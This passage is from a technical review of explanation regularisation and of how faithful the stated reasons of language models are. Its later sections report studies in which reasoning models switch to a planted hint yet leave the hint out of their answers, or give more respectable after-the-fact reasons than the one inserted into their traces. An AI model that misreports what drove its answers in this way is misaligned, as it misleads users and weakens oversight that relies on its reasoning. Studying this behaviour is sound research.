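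λ₁ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-back data, which cannot reveal a shortcut that works on both the training and held-back data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. In their test, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but much larger values reduced the model to guessing.

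Marking the grey squares in the corners of the digit images as irrelevant raised the network's test accuracy from 55 per cent to roughly the 96 per cent it achieves on ordinary digits. In a second experiment, the researchers combined flower and tumour measurements so that a network could use either set. Its accuracy averaged 92 per cent but fell to 81 per cent when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. After training with a penalty for using the flower measurements, the network was almost equally accurate with and without them.

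The penalty can work with few marks. A network could sort the small coloured images by their corners or by their top row. Marks on 50 images, 0.2 per cent of the data, were enough to switch it to the top-row rule, provided every training batch included some of the marked images.

These are clear successes, but the researchers had planted the bad evidence themselves and knew where it was. When nobody knows where the bad evidence is, they suggest training a series of models, each with a penalty on the features that earlier models used most, and letting an expert choose among them. One extra round restored normal accuracy on the digits. On the newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from round to round.

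### Two losses for human rationales

Du and colleagues start with rationales that mark the good evidence in film and beer reviews. They compute attribution scores by deleting short phrases, or whole sentences in long reviews, because deleting single words leaves odd fragments. They use two losses for each text with a rationale.

The *confident* loss sums the absolute scores of all the unmarked words and averages the total over the labels. When words are scored by single-word deletion, removing the question mark lowers Model B's probability for "negative" from 0.95 to 0.62, so its confident loss is at least 0.33, compared with close to zero for Model A.

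The *uncertain* loss applies to what remains when the rationale is gone, here "A , film that its cast ?". Without its evidence, a good model should be less sure of the label, and no remaining word should stand out. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of the correct label on the full text, the loss is

−|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)| − α × (how evenly the scores are spread)

The difference inside the bars is the comprehensiveness of the human rationale. It is 0.05 for Model B and 0.45 for Model A, so Model A has the lower loss. The absolute value is a weakness in the formula, because the loss would fall just as much if a model became *more* confident of the correct label without the rationale.

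Du and colleagues trained three kinds of network on 1,500 film reviews: a CNN, which detects short phrases; an LSTM, which processes words in order; and a network with attention. They tested these on held-out reviews from the same collection and on two other collections, Kaggle and Polarity. They also tried a much simpler use of rationales, adding the marked passages to the training data as extra texts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

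| Test data | Network | Labels only | Rationales as extra texts | Rationale losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reviews | CNN | 93.7 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
| | LSTM | 93.2 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| | Attention | 94.7 | 93.8 | 94.5 |
| Kaggle | CNN | 74.3 | 76.5 | 78.4 |
| | LSTM | 73.6 | 73.9 | 75.7 |
| | Attention | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 |
| Polarity | CNN | 60.7 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| | LSTM | 62.6 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
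| | Attention | 64.8 | 65.3 | 65.7 |

The rationale losses made little difference on held-out reviews but raised accuracy on new data in all six cases, by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points. One would expect this if the networks had stopped using shortcuts that work only in the original collection. But on Polarity, the extra texts helped nearly as much as the losses.

Some of the gain came without any human evidence. For texts without a rationale, Du and colleagues use a third loss that encourages the model to rely on few words. With this loss alone, the CNN gained 1.4 points on Kaggle and 0.7 on Polarity, about a third of its full gain on each.

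When the researchers made 10 per cent of the marks in the rationales wrong, accuracy on the new collections fell clearly. Deleting some of the marks did much less harm. Rationales for 500 reviews worked about as well as rationales for 1,500.

### Larger gains on new data

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) make the strongest case for explanation regularisation in *ER-TEST*, which compares six ways of measuring the mismatch and several attribution methods. They trained a transformer on short film-review sentences from SST and tested it on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and long film reviews. They trained another on sentence pairs from e-SNLI and tested it on MultiNLI. The table shows results for two of the penalties, both based on gradients. "Absolute error" is the mismatch in the worked example above. "Order" requires only that each marked word score higher than every unmarked one. The figures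 are accuracy for reviews and F1 for sentence pairs, both out of 100.

| Training | SST (same source) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (same source) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Absolute error | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Order | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |

The order penalty was the best of the six on MultiNLI but did worse than ordinary training on all three new kinds of review. A developer could not predict this from its score on SST, and so has little basis for choosing a penalty without data from the new source.

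Models trained with the absolute-error penalty also lost less performance on contrast sets, in which small edits reverse the label of a review. Their scores fell by 1.3 points, compared with 3.3 for models given ordinary training. Most of the penalties also reduced failures on template sentences that test vocabulary, negation and typing errors, but not on those that swap one name for another.

Rationales can come from word lists instead of from marking each text. Joshi and colleagues marked every word in their texts that was on either of two general lists of emotional words. With these rationales, the absolute-error penalty worked slightly better on the new kinds of review than it did with text-by-text rationales. The word lists did worse on contrast sets and template sentences, where a label often depends on how words combine.

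Marking evidence can be quicker than labelling. On average, crowd workers took 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 seconds to mark evidence for a label they had been given, and 263 seconds to do both. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, half an hour of marking improved performance on new data about as much as 24 hours of labelling more sentences. The benefit of marking alone then levelled off.

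However, much of the largest gain in the table may be due to luck. Joshi and colleagues averaged over three training runs, and the runs with labels alone varied widely on long film reviews, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Ferreira and colleagues later used the same type of model, training sentences and absolute-error penalty, but ran each setting 15 times. Their gradient penalty raised F1 only from 91.0 to 91.1 on long film reviews and from 94.4 to 94.7 on Yelp. A penalty on attention did better, reaching 93.1 and 95.1. They noticed that the improvement came largely from fewer runs generalising very badly, which is useful but different from improving a typical model.

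### Steering attention in hate speech detection

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) describes *Supervised Rational Attention*, a method that penalizes one of BERT's 144 attention units for differing from the majority rationale. The penalty is the squared difference between the two, added to the classification loss with a weight of 10. It applies only to offensive and hateful posts, the only ones with rationales. The trained model presents the same unit's attention as its explanation.

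On HateXplain, the model's evidence matched human evidence far better than in earlier work. Its IOU F1 was 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier model, and its token F1 was 0.651, compared with 0.506. Its classification F1 was 0.682, barely above the 0.674 of ordinary BERT.

These figures, though, are as weak as the earlier attention-based scores on HateXplain as evidence that the classifier now uses better reasons, because they come from the same unit that training had pushed towards the marks. The trained unit's comprehensiveness was slightly lower than that of ordinary BERT's attention (0.417 against 0.447), although its sufficiency was better (−0.013 against 0.057). On Portuguese posts, comprehensiveness was 0.454 for the trained unit and 0.909 for LIME's highlights on an ordinary version of the same model. The words the unit highlighted apparently mattered much less to the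 prediction than the words LIME found.

Two further results suggest that this unit's attention has little to do with the label. When Eilertsen and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty from 0 to 100, token F1 rose from 0.122 to 0.678 while classification performance stayed about the same. Every unit they tried training in the upper half of the model gave similar results. If a developer can redirect almost any unit's attention without affecting the classifier's accuracy, the classifier may well be getting its evidence elsewhere.

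Eilertsen and colleagues give the example of a friendly post containing a slur that its writer uses as a term of affection. The trained unit put 99 per cent of its attention on the slur, and the model correctly labelled the post normal. They take this as a sign that the model understands identity terms in context. They may be right, but the attention on the slur does not explain the label, since a slur on its own would be a reason to call the post hateful.

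The effect on fairness was mixed. The model was better than ordinary BERT at separating harmful posts that mention a group from normal posts that don't (an AUC of 0.835 against 0.757). But it was worse at separating harmful from normal posts when both mention a group (0.714 against 0.762), the distinction that matters to someone who writes "I am a gay man".

### How a model can satisfy the penalty without changing its evidence

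The numbers at each position in a transformer's last layer include information from other words. A model can therefore reduce a penalty on that layer's attention to zero while still relying on the same evidence as before.

A version of Model B could have two layers. The first layer checks whether the text ends in a question mark and writes the answer, 1 or 0, at every position. The second layer gives a third of its attention to each of "dull", "lifeless" and "wastes", averages the values stored there, and labels the review negative if the average is 1. Its attention matches the human rationale perfectly, so the explanation loss is zero. But those values depend only on whether the text ends in a question mark, not on the three words. If we replace the question mark with a full stop, the average becomes 0 and the label flips.

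A gradient penalty has a different limitation, because gradients describe only the effects of very small changes. A model can be insensitive to tiny adjustments in a question mark's embedding and still change its answer when a full stop replaces the question mark.

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether real models do something like this by measuring the match with human rationales using attribution methods that were not used in training. Besides attention rollout, they used *ALTI* and *DecompX*, which trace each word's information through all the layers. The table gives each method's AUC against the rationales, where 50 is chance level, on sentences from the same source as the training data.

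| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Same penalty, mismatch forced low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 |
| Penalty on attention rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Same penalty, mismatch forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 |

The ordinary penalty on last-layer attention raised the match with the human marks from 35.6 to 78.6, as measured by attention itself. The match did not change when measured by DecompX, and it rose a little when measured by ALTI. When the researchers checked each layer's attention, only the last layer's had moved towards the human marks. They conclude that the model keeps its other computations in lower layers, where the penalty does not reach. Training makes whatever change lowers the loss most easily,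 and rearranging one layer's attention is easier than learning to classify from different words.

DecompX and ALTI also produce estimates, and they do not fully agree. But Herrewijnen and colleagues found the same thing on other datasets with SHAP, which does not look inside the model. How well a model's attention matched the human marks had no relation to how well its SHAP scores matched them. An overlap score can therefore be used to judge such training only if it comes from a method that the training did not use.

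### What real reliance costs

The penalty on attention rollout is harder to satisfy by rearranging one layer, and with ordinary training it had almost no effect (27.9 to 28.7). Ferreira and colleagues had chosen λ by classification performance, and a λ large enough to change rollout made classification worse. So they reversed the priorities. They first trained a model on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go, then trained classifiers under the condition that the loss stay close to that minimum:

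minimise the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ *b*

This changed the evidence, and all four methods in the last row of the table show a much better match with the rationales. But F1 fell on every test set, from 94.4 to 91.1 on the original source, from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp and from 91.0 to 89.6 on long film reviews. A similar constraint on gradients did even worse, with an average F1 of 75.8 on long film reviews and large differences between runs.

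These results count against the idea that relying more on human evidence always helps, but the condition was extreme because it required the model's scores to match the rationales about as closely as they could. A milder shift might do less harm. The SST rationales are also a rough standard, because researchers derived them from ratings of individual phrases instead of asking people to mark the evidence for each label. The experiment covers only one model and one task.

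Resck and colleagues studied the exchange between accuracy and plausibility in more detail. Their loss contains no attribution method. They train the classifier on full texts as usual and also on the rationale by itself, which must get a higher score for the correct label than random selections of words from the same text:

rationale loss = −ln [ exp(*g*(rationale)) / Σ exp(*g*(selection)) ]

Here *g* is the model's score for the correct label before it becomes a probability, and the sum runs over the rationale and the random selections. If Model B gives a score of 0.4 to the rationale, 2 to a random selection that includes the question mark, and 0 to another random selection, its loss is 1.89. If Model A gives 3 to the rationale and 0 to both random selections, its loss is 0.09.

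The researchers then varied the weight on this loss and looked for *Pareto-optimal* models, meaning that no other model did at least as well on both losses and better on at least one. They picked a good compromise from these models for each of nine combinations of dataset and model. The table shows the change from ordinary training in percentage points, with plausibility measured by the AUPRC of LIME's scores.

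| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain, without "offensive" posts | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 |
| | Word frequencies | −9.35 | +6.96 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 |
| | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 |
| | Word frequencies | +0.56 | +0.85 |
| Tweets, positive or negative | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 |
| | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 |
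| | Word frequencies | +0.24 | +0.40 |

Plausibility and accuracy both improved in five of the nine cases, so plausibility can improve without a loss of accuracy. But most of the gains are small, and the researchers chose these models by their results on the test data, which inflates the figures somewhat. A model that is too simple to label well from the marked words alone can lose a lot of accuracy as its plausibility improves, as the word-frequency classifier did on HateXplain.

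Resck and colleagues also answer an ethical objection from Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that developers should not pursue plausibility because a system that aims to convince people may give them false justifications. Resck and colleagues reply that their training never involves the explanation method, so the model cannot learn to manipulate it. They also adjust only the final layer, so training cannot move computations into lower ones. This is an advantage over a penalty on attention. However, a model that scores the rationale highly may still use the question mark when it gets the full text.

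The trade-off between plausibility and classification performance also depends on how people marked the evidence. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) trained the attention of small recurrent networks on human rationales. Plausibility improved with little or no loss in classification performance on HateXplain and restaurant reviews, but classification got worse on e-SNLI. The researchers blame the annotation instructions, which led people to leave out words that the two sentences share. A model needs those words to detect that both sentences are about the same thing.

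### Random words as a control

If human rationales improve a classifier because they mark the right words, marking the wrong words should not help. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this by replacing each rationale with the same number of random words, avoiding the marked ones where possible. They trained BERT and a newer model, DeBERTa, to judge sentiment, hate speech and the stance a text takes on a topic.

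Randomly chosen words often helped about as much as words marked by people, both on the original source and on new ones, and the gains were largest when the models had only 100 or 200 training texts. To check whether the penalty acts as noise that hinders memorising, the researchers shuffled the labels so that the models could learn them only by memorising individual texts. A BERT model trained without a penalty began to do so after about 100 training steps, but one trained with a penalty did not, whether the marked words were chosen by people or at random.

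The exception was the test with planted punctuation. In a set of 500 training film reviews, Herrewijnen and colleagues added question marks to some negative reviews and exclamation marks to some positive ones. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the two marks swapped. The table gives F1 for models trained with 75 per cent of the reviews altered. The BERT models used a squared-error penalty and the DeBERTa models used an absolute-error penalty.

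| Model | Training | Unaltered reviews | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Labels only | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| BERT | Human rationales | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| BERT | Random words | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | Labels only | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| DeBERTa | Human rationales | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa | Random words | 0.93 | 0.20 |

For BERT on unaltered reviews, training with human rationales made a large difference, while training with random words made almost none. Noise cannot explain this gap, and neither can a general push away from punctuation, because the random selections also left out question marks and exclamation marks. BERT had to be trained on which words to use instead.

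Even after training with human rationales, BERT got nearly every review wrong when the punctuation cue pointed to the wrong label. Its F1 was near zero, which means it almost always followed the cue. Suppose the model adds up two kinds of evidence, with a weight of 3 for the cue and 1 for words like "dull". In an unaltered review that mostly uses full stops, the cue contributes little, so the words determine the prediction. In a review with the cue reversed, the cue outweighs the words by 3 to 1. Training with rationales would then have taught BERT to use the right evidence as well as the shortcut.

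When only 25 per cent of the training reviews contained the cue, human rationales raised BERT's score on reversed reviews from 0.07 to 0.27, compared with 0.09 for random words. A heavier penalty also helped against the reversed cue when the words were human-marked. DeBERTa depended less on the cue from the start, so it had less to gain on unaltered reviews. These figures are averages of three runs. The advantage of human rationales varied with how the mismatch was measured. With the order penalty, for example, BERT scored about the same on unaltered reviews with human rationales (0.76) as with random words (0.77).

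### Which tasks benefit

Kamp and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing four small transformers on 14 versions of six text collections. The tasks included classifying sentiment, identifying hate speech, spotting arguments, and detecting whether a sentence contains a person's name or a certain kind of phrase. They added a penalty on last-layer attention and averaged three runs for each combination.

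| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1, out of 14 | Share of those gains that were consistent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0% |

That comes to 27 gains in 56 combinations, about as many as one would expect if the penalty had no effect on average, and only about ten held up when the researchers checked them against the variation between runs. The clearest gain was in BERT's ability to spot arguments. Its F1 rose by 14 per cent on topics missing from the training data, compared with 1 per cent on familiar topics. A model trained on arguments about the minimum wage can do well on that topic by learning its vocabulary, and the rationales may have steered BERT towards wording that carries over to other topics. But none of the other three models gained on unfamiliar topics, so this explanation is incomplete.

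Kamp and colleagues hoped that sufficiency would predict which tasks benefit from training on rationales, since rationales that are enough by themselves should also be good to train on. For BERT, the correlation was in the expected direction (−0.49), but with six collections it could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.33). For the other models it was weak or absent. A developer therefore can't use the sufficiency of rationales to decide whether to train on them.

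The study may understate what careful training can do, because it used the same penalty weight in every task. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that the best weight varies greatly with the dataset and the type of penalty. Tuning it takes many extra training runs, and, as Ross and colleagues warned, the weight that scores best on ordinary held-out data may be one that leaves the shortcut in place.

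### Does human evidence cause the gains?

The usual argument for explanation regularisation is that the penalty makes the model rely more on human-marked evidence, and that this reliance makes it more accurate on new data. Higher accuracy after training with rationales is consistent with this argument but does not establish either claim.

Ferreira and colleagues' results conflict with both. With the ordinary penalty on attention, accuracy on new data improved although the evidence apparently did not change. With the strict condition on rollout, the evidence changed and accuracy fell. Among models trained in the same way, those whose evidence matched the rationales better were no more accurate on new data. Random words often work as well as human-marked ones, so the ordinary penalty plausibly helps by making memorising harder.

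The best evidence on the other side comes from the planted punctuation, where the content of the rationales clearly mattered. The digits with grey squares support the same conclusion. In both cases the training data contained a shortcut so strong that a model needed to learn little else. Ordinary film reviews may contain no comparable shortcut, since BERT lost only about five points on the reviews that workers for Kaushik and colleagues had edited to reverse their labels.

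The experiments also differ in what the marks mean. Ross and colleagues marked features that they knew to be worthless, so a model lost no useful information by ignoring them. A human rationale marks only some of the good evidence, and the penalty discourages the model from using anything else. In a negative film review, the unmarked words often include further complaints that the annotator didn't need to justify the label. Forcing a model to ignore those complaints removes useful information, which could explain why Ferreira and colleagues' strictest models lost accuracy. If so, annotators would use their time better by marking shortcuts than by marking good words, at least where someone has already found the shortcut.

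None of these studies combines all the elements of a direct test. Ferreira and colleagues changed what their model relied on but did not compare human rationales with random words. Herrewijnen and colleagues made that comparison, but they used a penalty on attention that left the model's SHAP explanations unchanged. A direct test would moderately shift what models actually rely on, towards human-marked words in some models and random words in others, and then compare their accuracy on texts from a new source.

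## Stated reasons and missing evidence in language models

A language model can classify a text from written instructions and then explain its label when asked. A developer could enter "A dull , lifeless film that wastes its cast ?", ask for a label, and then ask which words justify it. This is easier than running an attribution method, and the reply is simple to compare with a human rationale. But the reply is only more text from the model, and a model that relied on the question mark could still list "dull", "lifeless" and "wastes" because those words usually appear in explanations of bad reviews.

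### Asking a model to pick out its evidence

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* tested four fairly small language models that anyone can download. The models classified sentences from film reviews, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about climate change against Wikipedia passages. The researchers compared the words each model picked out with the words people had marked, using only texts the model had classified correctly. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

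| Task | Agreement between models and people |
|---|---|
| Film reviews in English | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| News: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement was highest where a few obvious words are enough to decide the label. Articles about overtime contain words like "hours" and "day", whereas signs of vulnerability are more scattered and implicit. The low scores on climate claims are partly due to the task itself, since agreement among the human annotators was only 0.36.

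Models that matched the human rationales more closely did not necessarily classify better. Gemma 3 matched them best overall, but it had the lowest classification scores of the four models on the two hardest kinds of forced labour.

The researchers also masked the chosen words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the first few words chosen by the model had at least as much effect as masking the first few chosen by humans, and more than masking the top words from an attribution method. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears, because the comparison favours the model. The researchers tested the model's words and masked the most influential first, but masked the attribution method's words in the order the method ranked them. When they masked the model's words in random order, the effect was smaller. The result shows that the model relies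 on some of the words it selected, but not that it relies on all of them.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) replaces the human annotator with a simple linear classifier, whose word weights anyone can read. The paper finds that explanations differ systematically between correct and incorrect predictions. A linear classifier is a risky standard, though, because it can learn shortcuts of its own. For example, the five-review classifier from the first section would have given the question mark as evidence.

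### Counting the reasons an expert would give

Many reasons are hard to express by highlighting words, especially when the evidence is something missing from the text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, therefore compare reasons written as sentences. Their models perform a two-label classification task, choosing the better of two responses to a request. Developers use such classifiers as *reward models*, whose outputs guide the training of other language models.

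Their procedure, *MetaJudge*, starts from explanations that experts wrote for their own preferences:

1. GPT-5 splits each expert's explanation into separate, concrete points. The researchers keep comparisons with three to seven points.
2. The model under test lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. Every model lists the same number of reasons, such as five.
3. Another language model scores how well each of the model's reasons matches each of the expert's points, from 0 to 1. A vague reason that does not locate the problem scores 0.
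4. The procedure pairs reasons with points so that the total score is as high as possible, using each reason and each point at most once.

*Rationale consistency* is the average share of the expert's points that the model recovers:

rationale consistency = (1/*N*) Σ *S*(*k*) / *H*(*k*)

where *S*(*k*) = max over π of Σ *s*(*i*,*j*)

Here *N* is the number of comparisons, *H*(*k*) is the number of points the expert made in comparison *k*, *s*(*i*,*j*) is the match between point *i* and reason *j*, and π is a one-to-one pairing of points and reasons.

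The one-to-one rule stops a model from scoring well with a single broad reason. Suppose an expert gives three reasons for calling a review negative: the film is dull, it is lifeless, and it wastes its cast. A model gives only one, that the reviewer found the film boring and badly made. Even if the scorer judged that reason a full match for all three, only one match would count, and the model would score 1/3.

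In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips. The request set a limit of 100 characters and included the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. The expert preferred Response B, saying that Response A never names the product, uses hashtags, and exceeds the limit. The expert also said that Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, chose Response B. The smaller o3-mini cited as strengths its emojis, its clearly labelled options, and its heading, which describes the advertisements as under 100 characters, but recovered none of the four points. The larger o3 compared the actual lengths and identified the missing product name and B's omission of playing in advance, so it recovered three. Both models get full marks for accuracy. The heading resembles Model B's question mark, because a response can include such a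 heading without meeting the limit.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models. The more accurate models generally had higher rationale consistency, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 per cent lower than o3's at similar accuracy. Even the best models scored about 0.4 for consistency. All 19 predate today's strongest models, which may do better.

A score of 0.4 is not as poor as it looks. If a model can list only five reasons and the expert made seven points, the highest possible score is 5/7, or about 0.71. Experts also leave out valid points, just as annotators leave out valid words, and a second expert would not list everything the first one did. Comparing models with each other is more informative than measuring how far each falls short of 1. The comparison is also fairly stable, since two different scoring models gave almost identical results and the ranking of models changed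 little on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons with other annotators.

Wang and colleagues call correct judgements with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to an AI system that has different goals from its developers and behaves well during training so that they will not change those goals. A model can prefer a response for its emojis without trying to mislead anyone, so "right for the wrong reasons" describes o3-mini's choice better.

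### Rewarding reasons as well as answers

The same researchers then trained reward models for rationale consistency as well as correct verdicts. Ordinary training gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Their version multiplies this reward by a score for the reasons, which is higher when reasons that match the expert's come early in the model's list. If the expert made three points and the model's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.56. The final reward is then 0.56 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

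The table gives rationale consistency before and after training. The first column uses comparisons from the collection that supplied the training data.

| Training | Same collection | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for answers only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for answers and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on answers alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Rewarding reasons almost eliminated this fault. Consistency also rose from 25 to 37 per cent, but on creative writing it was less than two points higher than the untrained model's.

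Accuracy also improved on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, where the larger of two models scored 82.0 per cent after training on answers and reasons, against 75.7 per cent after training on answers only. This supports the idea that learning people's reasons helps a model judge new cases. The evidence would be stronger with a control like the random words that Herrewijnen and colleagues used, because rewarding any specific, checkable reasons might have helped as much as rewarding the experts' reasons.

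The consistency scores also have a familiar problem, because they measure what training rewarded, which was stating reasons like an expert's. In the same way, a penalty on attention reliably improves attention scores, whatever happens to the rest of the model. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the models began to give verdicts that conflicted with their own reasons.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used explanations written by larger models to train models that judge whether an image is persuasive. After training, the models' stated reasons fitted the images better and agreed more often with their verdicts, but there was a trade-off in how sensitive the verdicts were to changes in the parts of the image that the reasons mentioned.

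### Reasons that a model leaves out

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that led to its answer by planting a reason and checking whether the model mentions it. Most of these experiments use *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 such models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason. The traces did so in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best.

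These percentages depend heavily on the judge. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied a second method to the same cases and got 82.6 per cent. The method searched for phrases that signal an acknowledgement and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgement.

| Hint towards the wrong answer | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
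|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the professor but present the answer as the result of working through the question. The phrase search counts that mention, but the stricter judge counts it only if the trace treats the opinion as a reason for the answer. The choice of judge also changes which model looks best, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

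Users often see only the final answer, not the trace. With a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the models may have left out the hint because the prompt asked them to select an answer and did not ask what had influenced them.

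In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted a reason into the traces of three models, as if the model had produced it. For example, when the request was to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the inserted text rejected Einstein either for an absurd reason, hatred for humans, or for a more plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Across 50 such requests, the expected item, such as Einstein, appeared in more than 99 per cent of lists without the insertion and in 7 to 44 per cent of lists with it, depending on the model and the reason.

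The trace therefore does affect the answer. But when the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in only 1 to 18 per cent of replies when it was absurd, and in 14 to 71 per cent when it was plausible. More often they gave a more respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. These rates are low estimates, because Hao and colleagues counted only replies that presented the inserted reason as the model's own. Even so, a model's later explanation is weaker evidence than the trace it wrote before answering.

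Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it includes, since any short account of a large computation leaves things out. They took traces that the hint test had marked as unfaithful and replaced them with three dots. In many cases the answer changed, so the trace had contributed to it. They also found that a hint could influence the answer partly through a trace that never mentioned the hint.

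Their other argument is less convincing. They found that, for one small model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces for a question mentioned the hint was close to 90 per cent. But a 13 per cent chance per trace is enough to produce that result (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89 per cent). At that rate, a user who reads one explanation would usually see no mention of the hint. For hints in metadata or visual marks, generating more traces made little difference.

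Whether an explanation is incomplete or unfaithful matters less to someone checking for a shortcut, because an explanation that omits the question mark hides Model B's fault either way. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping reasoning traces for communication and monitoring, but not treating them as an explanation until someone has verified them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a plausible rationale shows that a model can produce reasons, but that it takes further evidence to show that the model can explain its decision. The paper notes that people have the same weakness. In psychological experiments, they give convincing reasons for choices that the experimenter has secretly switched.

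### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

An explanation that names what a model relied on should help someone predict how the model will behave when the input changes. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mainly on classification tasks with two labels. In one task, the model reads a short description of a patient and decides whether the patient has heart disease. Five other language models then try to predict the first model's answer for a patient who differs in one or two features, first without its explanation and then with it.

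The researchers measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30 per cent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent. They also helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The explanations therefore contain information about how the model decides, some of which an outsider could not easily supply.

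Some explanations made the predictions worse. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 was asked about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve.

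Like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, this test measures faithfulness but not the quality of the evidence. Model B would score well if it gave the question mark as the reason for its label.

The more direct check is to change the input and run the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this automatically for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which did not match what the code did with them. After the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made the error once in 30 attempts. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

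Karvonen and colleagues also warn against drawing broad conclusions from planted hints. They cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint, but by only 2 points on more general questions. Reading a model's internal activity was also no substitute for editing its input. Three tools for reading that activity did not help another language model predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour.

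### When the text does not support any label

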